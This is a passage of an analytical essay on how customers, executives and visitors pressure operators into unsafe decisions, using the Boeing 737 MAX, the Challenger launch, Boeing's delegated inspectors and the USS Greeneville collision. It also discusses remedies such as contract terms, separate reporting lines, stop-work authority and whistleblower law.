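Suppose hearing of a refusal halves each later company's chance of wrongly accepting, from 5% to 2.5%. The chance that at least one of four companies accepts the unsafe flight then falls from 18.5% to about 12%, more than double the risk of asking only one. Disclosure helps, but a hospital that calls eight companies and tells each one about earlier refusals can still end up with an unsafe flight.

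### Whether helicopter shopping is common, or always wrong

GAO looked for helicopter shopping in 2010 and found little evidence beyond anecdotes that it led to unsafe flights. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Finds Few Problems in Air Ambulance Industry* reports that a search of 464 safety reports covering 15 years found no cases of helicopter shopping and two of "call jumping", in which more than one helicopter responds to the same accident.

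The reports came from a voluntary system that some crews may not have known about, and the NTSB questioned whether GAO should have relied on it. GAO accepted that the system has limits but said few other sources existed. More fundamentally, pilots can't report helicopter shopping if they haven't been told of earlier refusals. The Zaleski pilot could not have reported it even if she had landed safely. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare. Hospitals' call records, matched against companies' records of refusals, would be a far better source.

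A stronger objection is that a second request is sometimes right. A storm may lie between the patient and one company's base but not another's, or one company's helicopter may be equipped to fly on instruments when another's is not. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Responsible “Helicopter Shopping” Through Selective Resource Management* argues that the term “helicopter shopping” puts the blame on hospital staff, who are not qualified to judge flying weather and reasonably expect pilots to do it. The association also points to crashes in which the pilots knew of earlier refusals and flew anyway.

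Greenwood, a flight physician, agrees that hospitals should not stop at one call, but gives an example of how a second call can go wrong. A helicopter sets out for a rural hospital and turns back at 00:40, ten miles short, because the cloud has dropped to 700 feet. The hospital calls another company without mentioning this. Official reports still show cloud at 1,000 feet, so the second crew accepts and reaches the hospital. The crew leaves with the patient at 02:00, meets the same low cloud five minutes later and returns to the hospital. The patient then goes by road and arrives at 03:30.

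Nobody crashed, but the patient lost time. The road journey took over an hour, so an ambulance that left when the first helicopter turned back could have arrived at about 02:00. The first crew had also learned where the cloud actually was, which no weather report showed. A hospital can sensibly call a second company that would come from another direction or fly on instruments, if it tells that company what the first crew saw and gets a road ambulance ready in the meantime.

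Hospitals under strain sometimes forget to mention a refusal, and a few may leave it out on purpose. Having the companies tell each other directly about refusals is safer. Websites for this already exist, but they depend on companies being willing to tell competitors that they are turning work away.

### What Boeing promised Southwest

A customer can also influence safety years before anyone faces a decision they could refuse. Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s, and in December 2011 it ordered 150 of a new version, the 737 MAX. Simulator training is expensive because the airline must pay for the simulator and take pilots off their normal flights. Boeing promised to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots who already flew the 737, which would have come to $150 million on the first order alone.

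The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing's manuals for airlines had not explained MCAS to pilots.

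After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in September 2020 that the drive to avoid simulator training, which the Southwest contract reinforced, had worked against safety. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more demanding certification and training. A Boeing engineer also complained internally that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed, partly because of its effect on training.

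The committee has good evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, but weaker evidence of how much the contract contributed to this. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus, and cheap training made the MAX attractive to every airline that already flew 737s, so it would have wanted to avoid simulators even without the promise to Southwest. Boeing added MCAS to correct the aircraft's handling, not because of the contract. Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals, but did not list the contract. Most plausibly, the contract strengthened a preference Boeing already had and made it harder for anyone inside the company to argue for more training.

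The amounts are similar to those in the simple model of a penalty for refusing. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Counting only Boeing's own money, saving $150 million was worthwhile if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than 0.75 percentage points. But a contract specified the $150 million, and most people at Boeing presumably thought a disaster was unlikely.

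Other customers bore some of the risk, because a promise to one customer can give a supplier a reason to discourage caution in another. Lion Air considered simulator training for its pilots in 2017, and Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX worked to talk the airline out of it. If one airline had asked for the training, regulators and other airlines might have wondered whether they needed to require it too.

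### Contract terms that make refusal cheaper

Southwest was right to worry, since it could not know in 2011 what training the finished aircraft would need. Boeing could have offered a fixed discount, whatever the regulator decided, and left Southwest to pay for any training. If both sides thought there was a 30% chance of a simulator requirement, a discount of $300,000 per aircraft would have had the same expected value as the conditional $1 million. Boeing would then have lost nothing under the contract by telling regulators everything about MCAS. Southwest would have had a reason to hope for less training, but it was not designing the aircraft. In general, the cost of a cautious finding should fall on a party that cannot influence the finding.

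For a single flight or voyage, the most useful contract term bars the customer from claiming damages for a delay or cancellation on safety grounds. But the operator still loses its fee if it cancels. Suppose a customer pays $20,000 for a charter flight, and the operator saves $8,000 in fuel and other expenses if it doesn't fly. Cancelling then costs the operator $12,000. If the contract entitles it to $12,000 for any cancellation on safety grounds, it makes the same profit whether or not it flies. A larger payment would make cancelling more profitable than flying, and customers would soon suspect the operator of falsely claiming bad weather.

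Customers may reasonably want proof that a pilot refused a flight for safety reasons. They could ask for the weather report or the risk form afterwards, but the contract should not limit payment for refused flights to those that would have broken a numerical minimum. If it did, the company would lose money whenever a pilot refused a flight that was legal but doubtful.

An alternative agreed beforehand is often cheaper than compensation. A contract for an evening flight to Aspen could specify that after a certain time the aircraft will go to Rifle instead, where cars will be waiting, and who will pay for them. The pilot then chooses between two plans that the customer has already accepted. A freight contract can likewise include a later delivery slot and a safe place for the driver to park. The parties have to settle these details early, because a customer who is already late is unlikely to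 find the alternative attractive.

The contract should also protect individuals. If a customer can have a pilot or a ship's master removed, that person has a reason not to refuse unsafe requests. A customer should be able to object to rudeness or incompetence, but not to have someone replaced for refusing on safety grounds.

Customers can use the same bargaining power to demand more safety, as Chevron did when it insisted on two pilots in its chartered helicopters. They can sometimes demand more than a regulator can. US law prevents states from requiring air ambulance companies to operate around the clock, but the Department of Transportation advised that a state could contract for 24-hour service. Groups representing state officials and transport providers told GAO that states could not afford this.

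The NTSB recommended that federal health programmes consider paying air ambulance operators according to how safe their transport was. The health department declined, arguing that every operator should meet the FAA's minimum standards. That treats the legal minimum as sufficient, so an operator that pays for a second pilot or better equipment must recover the cost elsewhere.

Even with these contract terms, the customer can choose another supplier next time, and an operator that depends on one customer for most of its income will still feel that pressure. It can limit the danger by taking on other customers before it needs them. A supplier with only one possible buyer, as the rocket-maker Thiokol had in NASA, cannot do this, so its managers and engineers have to be able to withstand the customer's displeasure.

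## Dealing with executives, and protecting those who refuse

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger from Florida the next morning because of the cold. NASA officials objected strongly, and by about 11 p.m. Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers and withdrawn the advice. The engineers were right about the danger. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

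### The night before Challenger

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. Thiokol built them in Utah from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and hot gas that escaped past both rings could destroy the shuttle. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening almost hour by hour. Thiokol's engineers learned in the afternoon that the temperature might be about 26°F at launch. In the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had got past the first ring in both boosters. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues in Utah to make sure that engineers, not programme managers, decided what to recommend.

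The main telephone conference with NASA began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The first ring would seal more slowly, and by the time gas got past it, the second might not seal at all. Somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

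Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, did not accept the reasoning. He asked Joe Kilminster, his counterpart at Thiokol, for his recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Witnesses remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, though he doubted they went out over the phone line. He said he was complaining that Thiokol wanted a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

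That complaint had some merit, and NASA was worse off for not having set a temperature limit earlier. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if the official launch criteria had included the 53°F limit.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the Thiokol group talked privately for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again, then stopped because he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot and gave up too. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision among themselves. According to Boisjoly, none of the engineers had spoken in favour of launching.

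When Thiokol returned to the call, Kilminster said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody answered. At the launch site, McDonald kept arguing against the launch, but NASA's managers told him the decision was not his concern. Mulloy then spoke by phone with Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Thomas and two other senior officials later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

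### Who had to prove what

A contractor normally had to convince NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he noticed the reversal only days later.

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on what engineers have to prove. Suppose the evidence had convinced everyone that the joint had a one in ten chance of failing. Engineers who had to show that the launch was safe couldn't do so, and it would stop, but if they had to show that the joint would fail, they couldn't do that either, and the launch would go ahead. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that he could never have proved the joints would all fail, because five of them did not.

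A chairman could have restored the usual rule by asking what evidence showed the boosters were safe at 26°F. Mulloy had two tests of an O-ring at 30°F, but they were done in a test device rather than an actual joint. The coldest test he knew of that included the putty protecting the rings was at 40°F. Nobody had evidence from the conditions in which Challenger was about to fly.

### Two explanations for the reversal

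The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The timing supports this, since the managers reversed themselves within about an hour of hearing NASA's reaction. They also had reason to worry about the contract, because Boisjoly had warned in a memo six months earlier that NASA might turn to a competitor or a flight might fail if the joint wasn't repaired in time.

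The managers described it differently. Mason said Hardy's remark made little difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason also said the private talk had brought out the neglected point that, in tests, an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Their denials may be sincere, but they are weak evidence, because managers may notice a customer's influence no better than Baron's pilots noticed a passenger's.

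Diane Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) offers another explanation for the Challenger disaster. Vaughan, a sociologist, was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and NASA seemed to be one. Reading the original documents in the archives changed her mind, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. She attributed it to the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

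The boosters' history fits this description. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. By March 1984 NASA was accepting that a ring might lose 0.090 inches, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, though a revised prediction had put the maximum at 0.070. Marshall responded with a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row.

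In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the request, why he wanted to close it, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

Vaughan explains why this seemed reasonable to the people doing it. Most flights came back with no damage to the boosters. When there was damage, the engineers could usually find and correct a local cause, such as a hole in the putty. Each safe return then added to the evidence that the next flight would be safe. Senior officials could not easily see the trend, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they relied on what each working group chose to present.

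The two explanations are closer than people often suppose. The Rogers Commission's report has a chapter on the years when NASA accepted the damage. In it, Feynman compares the practice to Russian roulette, saying that NASA lowered its standards a little each time "because we got away with it last time". Vaughan also gives production pressure a critical role. She thinks it shaped what seemed reasonable to both managers and engineers, without anyone weighing the schedule against the crew's lives.

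The Commission and Vaughan disagree about the managers' honesty. The Commission criticised Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself, while Vaughan found no rule that required Mulloy to pass this one on. Mulloy said he had considered it a matter for his own level and already resolved. Aldrich testified that critical problems were supposed to come to him, but he assumed that the people at Marshall had not considered this one significant enough to pass on.

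The temperature records support Vaughan on this point. On the night, the managers looked only at the flights that had suffered O-ring damage, which had taken place at many different temperatures. The pattern appears only with the undamaged flights included:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data exaggerates the result somewhat. Investigators made this comparison after the accident. Boisjoly and Thompson badly wanted to stop the launch and would surely have used it if they had thought of it, so it is hard to believe that the managers knew how strong the case against launching was and hid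 it.

The private discussion at Thiokol supports the Commission's conclusion. The engineers held to their advice, while the managers responsible for dealing with the customer changed their minds. Both groups had lived through the same years of accepted damage and were looking at the same charts, so if familiarity with the damage were the whole explanation, their views should have shifted the same way.

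Both were probably necessary. Years of tolerated damage had left the engineers without a clear argument, and NASA's anger made their weak one seem worthless. But according to Vaughan, by the end of the evening all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage but not a catastrophe, which helps explain why none of them spoke when NASA asked for objections.

People often cite the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 as confirmation of Vaughan's theory. Foam had struck the wing during launch, as it had on earlier flights. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that managers turned down the engineers' request for satellite images of the damage. A chapter of the investigation board's report found the same pattern in the Columbia and Challenger accidents, but Vaughan wrote that chapter, so it isn't independent support for her theory.

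### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The same conflict can occur inside one factory. The FAA allows companies to do some of the inspecting and certifying of new airliners on its behalf. AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates* outlines this programme, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The members of Boeing's ODA unit apply the FAA's standards, but they are Boeing employees and work alongside people who have aircraft to deliver.

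In August 2020, the FAA alleged that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on members of the unit or interfered with their work, and that Boeing had set up the unit improperly (FAA, 2020). The agency proposed penalties of $1.25 million and settled the two cases in 2021 for $1.21 million.

Between those dates, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large aircraft to interfere with an ODA member's work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving members duties that conflict with their inspections. Members must report interference to an office the company designates, which must investigate and send credible reports to the FAA. The FAA can fine the supervisor personally.

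The pressure continued. On 12 September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. They included actions connected with the accident of 5 January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Separately, a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

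The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the member gave in or whether the other employee was a supervisor. The employee's role matters because the 2020 ban on interference applies only to supervisors. At that time the FAA itself was issuing the final airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the disputed signature was presumably for an earlier step. According to Michigan Public (2025), Boeing told reporters it was reviewing the penalty and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024.

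Boeing paid the full US$3.1 million fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only on 2 September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) carries the Reuters story, which includes Senator Richard Blumenthal's earlier complaint that Boeing could absorb such fines as "the cost of doing business". The size of the fine supports his complaint. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, but the fine for hundreds of violations was less than a tenth of what an airline pays for one 737 MAX.

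Withdrawing the delegation hurts Boeing more, because the company must then wait for the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. It began to return this power in September 2025, the same month it proposed the fines, by having Boeing and the FAA issue certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored it for all aircraft of both types, citing eight months of data that showed consistent production quality.

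Even if those data show that the aircraft are good, they don't prove that an inspector could safely reject a bad one. The FAA also said that its inspectors would check whether Boeing's employees could report problems without fear of retaliation. That is worth doing, but employees who are afraid may not admit it to an FAA inspector on the factory floor. The FAA could learn more from the unit's records: how often members refuse to sign, whether they refuse less often near the end of a quarter, and what jobs those who refused hold a year later.

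### Separate reporting lines

The first protection for people who refuse is a boss who isn't responsible for delivering the product on time. NASA lacked this at Marshall, where the safety staff reported to the head of the engineering organisation whose work they were checking. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference. Mulloy could also waive a launch constraint that came from his own project, so he was responsible for both keeping the schedule and stopping an unsafe launch.

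Safety staff who report separately from the production side can still fail if they depend on it for information. NASA had internal and external safety panels, and its launch reviews were deliberately adversarial, but Vaughan found that reviewers could challenge only what the working groups showed them. Safety staff need their own access to test results, and enough technical knowledge to ask for results nobody has offered. They also need to be present when a decision changes. At Thiokol, that happened during a private half-hour discussion.

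Boeing's ODA unit shows another weakness. Its members could contact the FAA, but colleagues could still pressure them at work. An inspector who works in the same factory as the people waiting for a signature may need a rule that requests about a particular aircraft go through the head of the unit, so that no one with a delivery date to meet approaches the inspector directly.

### Written reasons for overruling an objection

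William Rogers, who led the Commission, complained during the hearings that too many people had testified to saying "maybe" or not voting. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that he wanted a process that made people take a position, and said "you should have a record of it".

The Challenger decision left a record. Hardy asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it. At about five the next morning, NASA's managers showed it to William Lucas, the director of Marshall. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, but he took the fax as proof that everyone now agreed and did not raise the matter with the officials in charge of the launch. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were opposed.

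The document misled Lucas because the people who had overruled the objection wrote it on their own. Boisjoly did not see the final version until the following day. It is safer for the objector to write the objection and the manager to answer it on the same page, which should then go to the next level of management before the operation starts. On a telephone call, the chairman should ask each engineer by name whether they object, since a general question lets people stay silent without agreeing.

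Writing down the reasons for overruling an objection takes perhaps ten minutes. It also makes overruling someone slightly unpleasant, which is part of its purpose. Managers can start filling in the form with stock phrases, but an auditor can check for this by reading a sample of the answers to see whether each one addresses the particular objection. Written reasons would also have done less about the normalization of deviance, because NASA had written reasons for accepting the damage after many of the earlier flights. Besides an expiry date, a waiver needs a reviewer who has not signed the previous ones. Someone should also keep a single chart of every flight, including the uneventful ones.

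### Pay that does not depend on the schedule

A manager who earns a bonus for delivering on time pays personally for every refusal. Removing the bonus is cheap and easy to verify.

Companies often go further and pay for safety. After the door plug accident, Boeing told staff that safety and quality measures would make up 60% of the score for annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business, where financial results had previously counted for 75%. But if a bonus depends on low defect or injury counts, employees can earn it by reporting fewer of them. Paying for completed inspections, or for reports that lead to a repair, is harder to abuse, though people can still file trivial reports.

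Changing the bonus also leaves the larger rewards in place. Thiokol's managers had to deal with the same NASA officials the next week, and nobody has suggested that they were thinking about a bonus that night. A company can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the customer relationship announce a refusal, such as a chief engineer who doesn't negotiate contracts. Lund should have filled that role at Thiokol, but Mason asked him to think like a manager.

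### The right to stop work

*Stop-work authority* is the right of any worker to halt an operation they believe is unsafe, without being punished for it. US offshore rules require it, and many companies elsewhere have adopted it voluntarily. It is easy to announce, so the important question is how often workers use it.

Public records of stoppages are scarce, but surveys suggest people hold back more often than they step in. In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed about 2,600 workers, who said they intervened in roughly 40% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw. People tend to overstate how well they behave, so the real share may be lower. A survey on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, a few weeks before it exploded in 2010, found safety management relatively strong overall. Even so, 46% of the crew who answered believed some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe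 situations, according to the presidential commission on the oil spill.

People in a group rarely decide independently whether to speak up about a hazard. Each may take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, or wait for someone more senior to speak. If five workers noticed the same hazard and each independently had a 39% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one would speak is about 92%, but in a real group it can be lower. When NASA asked whether anyone disagreed with launching Challenger, several people on the call disagreed but didn't say so.

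Stop-work authority works better for a hazard that one person can see, such as a loose load over somebody's head, than for a disputed judgement. In his essay *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly later called the private discussion an unethical way of making the decision, but at the hearings he said that management had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. If Thiokol had given its engineers the right to stop the launch, one of them would have had to use it against four managers and an impatient customer, on evidence he could not quantify. He might have done so if the rule had required him only to doubt that the launch was safe. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so a single engineer who repeated his doubts on the open line might well have stopped the launch.

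A company that wants to know whether its workers believe they have the right to stop work should count stoppages and look at what happened after each one. If a site had none in a year, either it is remarkably safe or its workers are afraid to stop. Managers can make stopping easier by thanking people in front of their colleagues when their alarm turns out to be false, because workers who expect to look foolish will wait until they are certain. Managers should also pay contractors for the time lost, since otherwise only those who can afford the loss can use the right in practice.

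### What the law can do for someone who refused

US law protects some employees from retaliation for raising safety problems. In aviation, the main protection comes from a 2000 statute called AIR21. It originally covered airlines and their contractors, and the 2020 Act extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. In the nuclear industry, a rule called 10 CFR 50.7 covers companies that hold or seek a reactor licence, and their contractors.

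| | AIR21 | 10 CFR 50.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Protects people who report violations | Yes | Yes |
| Names refusal as a protected act | No | Yes, if the employee has told the employer what is illegal |
| Time to complain to the Department of Labor | 90 days | 180 days |

An aviation employee should therefore state the safety violation when refusing, preferably in writing, so that the refusal also counts as a report. Truck drivers face a similar condition under the coercion rule.

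Under AIR21, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, not that it was the only reason. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. If the employee wins, the employer may have to reinstate them with back pay. Under the nuclear rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also fine the company or suspend its licence for retaliating. The rule also forbids employment agreements that discourage workers from going to the regulator.

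Most whistleblower complaints fail. GAO looked at all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforced in 2007 and found that about a fifth of complaints ended in the employee's favour, nearly all through settlements. Officials upheld a similar share of truck drivers' complaints. These figures give an idea of how an employee might see the odds, but neither shows how aviation or nuclear workers fare, and some of the failed complaints will have been groundless.

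Suppose losing a job would cost an engineer $100,000 and a successful complaint would recover all of it. With a one in five chance of success, the engineer's expected loss is still $80,000, before legal fees. Someone with good evidence has better odds but still has to wait. OSHA is supposed to investigate an AIR21 complaint within 60 days but often takes much longer, and either side can appeal. Meanwhile, the engineer needs work in an industry where other employers may have heard about the dispute.

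Legal remedies also come too late to affect the operation itself, since an engineer might win reinstatement two years after the launch. A manager determined to get a signature can also move the reluctant person to other work and call it a reorganisation. Employers can partly address this by requiring someone outside the production line to approve any dismissal, transfer or poor appraisal of a person who has raised a safety objection in the past year. A few lazy employees might raise objections to protect themselves, so the reviewer should be able to approve the action when the evidence for it predates the objection.

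## Controlling who is in the room

Visitors can change a decision just by being there, whereas a customer or an executive usually has to say something to somebody. Visitors take up room that the crew needs, talk to people who should be watching instruments, and have to be home by a certain time. Crew members hesitate to voice doubts in front of them, and the person in charge may want to impress them. All of this seems to have happened aboard the submarine USS Greeneville on 9 February 2001, before it surfaced underneath the Japanese training ship Ehime Maru and killed nine people.

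### A day at sea for sixteen guests

The US Navy takes civilians to sea to build public support. In 2000, submarines of its Pacific force carried 1,354 guests on 51 trips, according to the NTSB's *Marine Accident Brief*. Navy instructions allowed these trips only as part of voyages planned for other reasons. The submarine Greeneville had been due to begin a longer voyage on 9 February 2001, but its captain, Commander Scott Waddle, got his superiors' permission to postpone it until after the weekend and still take the guests out for the day.

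A Navy court of inquiry later found that hosting the guests was the submarine's sole mission that day (Nathman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001, *Court of Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Collision Between USS Greeneville*). About 18 of the crew stayed ashore for training, including six sonar operators and their chief. People who were not on the duty list for their posts filled nine of the 13 stations in the control and sonar rooms. One of the three sonar staff was a trainee without the dedicated supervisor that the rules required. A control-room screen that repeated the sonar display was broken, so the officer directing the submarine had to walk to the sonar room to see the display.

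The submarine's demonstrations were due to start at 12:30, and it was due at a point off Pearl Harbor at 14:00. But the officers' dining room seated only ten, so the guests ate in two sittings, and the second ended at about 12:45. The captain then signed souvenir photographs in his cabin. When his second in command reminded him of the time, he answered, "Well, I guess we are going to be late." The demonstrations began at 13:16, 46 minutes late.

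A submerged submarine finds other ships mainly by listening. Sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. To work out the distance, the crew holds a steady course for about three minutes, turns, and holds another, watching how fast the direction changes. It changes quickly if the ship is close and slowly if it is far away. The Greeneville had been tracking the Ehime Maru since 12:32 but was sailing almost straight towards it, so the direction barely changed and the crew assumed the ship was far away.

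Fifteen of the guests came into the control room at about 13:10 with Captain Robert Brandhuber, the chief of staff of the Pacific submarine force. Including the crew, 33 people were now in the control and sonar rooms. Waddle showed the guests where to stand for the best view. Some stood in front of two screens that the officer of the deck used to follow other ships while directing the submarine's movements. Others blocked a paper chart on which a technician was supposed to plot those ships. The technician stopped filling it in and told nobody.

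For the next 15 minutes the submarine climbed, dived and turned at high speed while Waddle gave the guests a running commentary. The turns scrambled the sonar display. At 13:31 he told the officer of the deck to reach periscope depth within five minutes. Going to periscope depth is dangerous because the submarine can hit a ship that the crew hasn't noticed. Waddle's orders and the Navy's manuals required several precautions, most of which he cut short.

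| Step | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for periscope depth | At least 8 minutes | Captain allowed 5 |
| Briefing on nearby ships | Yes | None |
| First steady course | 3 minutes | 91 seconds |
| Second steady course | 3 minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Periscope search | More than 3 minutes | 66 seconds |

Completing the two steady courses and the periscope search would have taken about five more minutes, on a trip that was already going to be late. The NTSB calculated that over two full courses the Ehime Maru's direction from the submarine would have changed by about 50 degrees instead of about 10. That would have shown the crew that the ship was close.

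The technician had another chance to give a warning. At 13:37:48, as the submarine rose, his computer showed the Ehime Maru 4,000 yards away and approaching. He was supposed to report any ship that near, but he told the court that he was rushing and did not notice the distance. Waddle had already announced that he had "a good feel" for the ships around them. He took the periscope from the officer of the deck, searched briefly through haze and swell, and missed the white ship about 2,300 yards away. The technician then saw a ship at 3,000 yards on his computer, but decided that the computer must be wrong because nobody had seen a ship through the periscope.

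Brandhuber also thought that everything was happening too quickly. He decided to raise it with Waddle after they returned to port.

Waddle had told the navigator that he would cancel the last demonstration, an emergency surfacing, but then ordered it. In this maneuver, compressed air blows the water out of the ballast tanks, and once that begins, nobody can stop the submarine from rising. Waddle put one guest at the helm, another at the air valves and a third at the alarm, with crew members supervising. At 13:43 the submarine's rudder cut through the Ehime Maru's hull, and the ship sank within ten minutes. Four students, two teachers and three crew members died.

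### How much the guests mattered

The NTSB concluded that the guests' presence and the way the crew accommodated them had made the operation less safe, though the guests did not directly cause the collision. Its summary of the case, *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel*, lists the failure of the crew, and the captain in particular, to manage the visitors as a contributing cause. The Navy's court was a little milder, concluding that the guests "indirectly affected the performance of key watchstanders" and hindered the flow of information about nearby ships, according to Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US armed forces.

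Waddle agreed with the investigators that he was responsible, but disagreed that the guests had changed how the crew worked. He told Stars and Stripes two years later that "the guests had no impact on the performance of my crew", and that as captain he was responsible for keeping them out of the way.

The technician testified that the guests did not interfere with his duties, according to Nathman and colleagues. But he also said that he abandoned the chart partly because of where they were in the room, and he told the NTSB that he had never maintained it on earlier trips while civilians were in the control room. He may have grown so used to working around guests that he no longer counted it as interference. The blocked chart probably made no difference anyway, because neither Waddle nor the officer of the deck tried to read it.

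The guests also seem to have worsened problems that the submarine already had. A rear admiral testified that the sonar trainee was unsupervised because the supervisor had orders to act as a tour guide, according to The Japan Times' *Guests, failure of display cited at start of Greeneville inquiry* (2001). But the court found that the crew already routinely let trainees work without a dedicated supervisor. Waddle also had an existing habit of giving detailed orders himself. The navigator had raised it with him the month before, worried that the younger officers were losing practice.

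The schedule probably did more harm than the crowding. Waddle denied that he had hurried, and pointed out that a captain in a hurry would not have stayed in his cabin signing photographs. But in his 2003 autobiography, as the NTSB noted, he wrote that he had rushed the demonstrations because the guests had an appointment ashore. This later account fits better with his order to reach periscope depth in five minutes, a deadline he admitted even his experienced officers would probably have missed.

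The emergency surfacing would have been easier to skip if Waddle had had no guests to impress. That morning he had taken them down to a classified depth so that they would have "something special to say" about the trip. Brandhuber recalled Waddle saying during the turns that he would challenge any other submarine to perform them so well. Waddle told the court that the surfacing was partly for the crew's training, but in a memo printed in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001), the commander who approved the court's findings called it a demonstration for the civilians.

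The guests did not have to behave badly for any of this to happen. One of them, Ken Wyatt, told Stars and Stripes that nobody was jostling, talking or distracting the crew, "because we were told not to". The court heard from none of the guests, on the grounds that other witnesses had covered the relevant points and that some guests did not want to take part. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Navy's Shared Responsibility* accused the Navy of avoiding a central factor. The Navy had an interest in protecting a programme it valued, but the NTSB, which had no such interest, reached much the same conclusion.

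### Executives who looked at the wrong hazard

Senior managers visit hazardous sites partly to improve safety, and they can do more about what they find than civilian visitors can. On 20 April 2010, two executives from BP and two from Transocean flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was having the well drilled, and Transocean owned the rig. About seven hours after they arrived, oil and gas burst out of the well and exploded, killing 11 workers.

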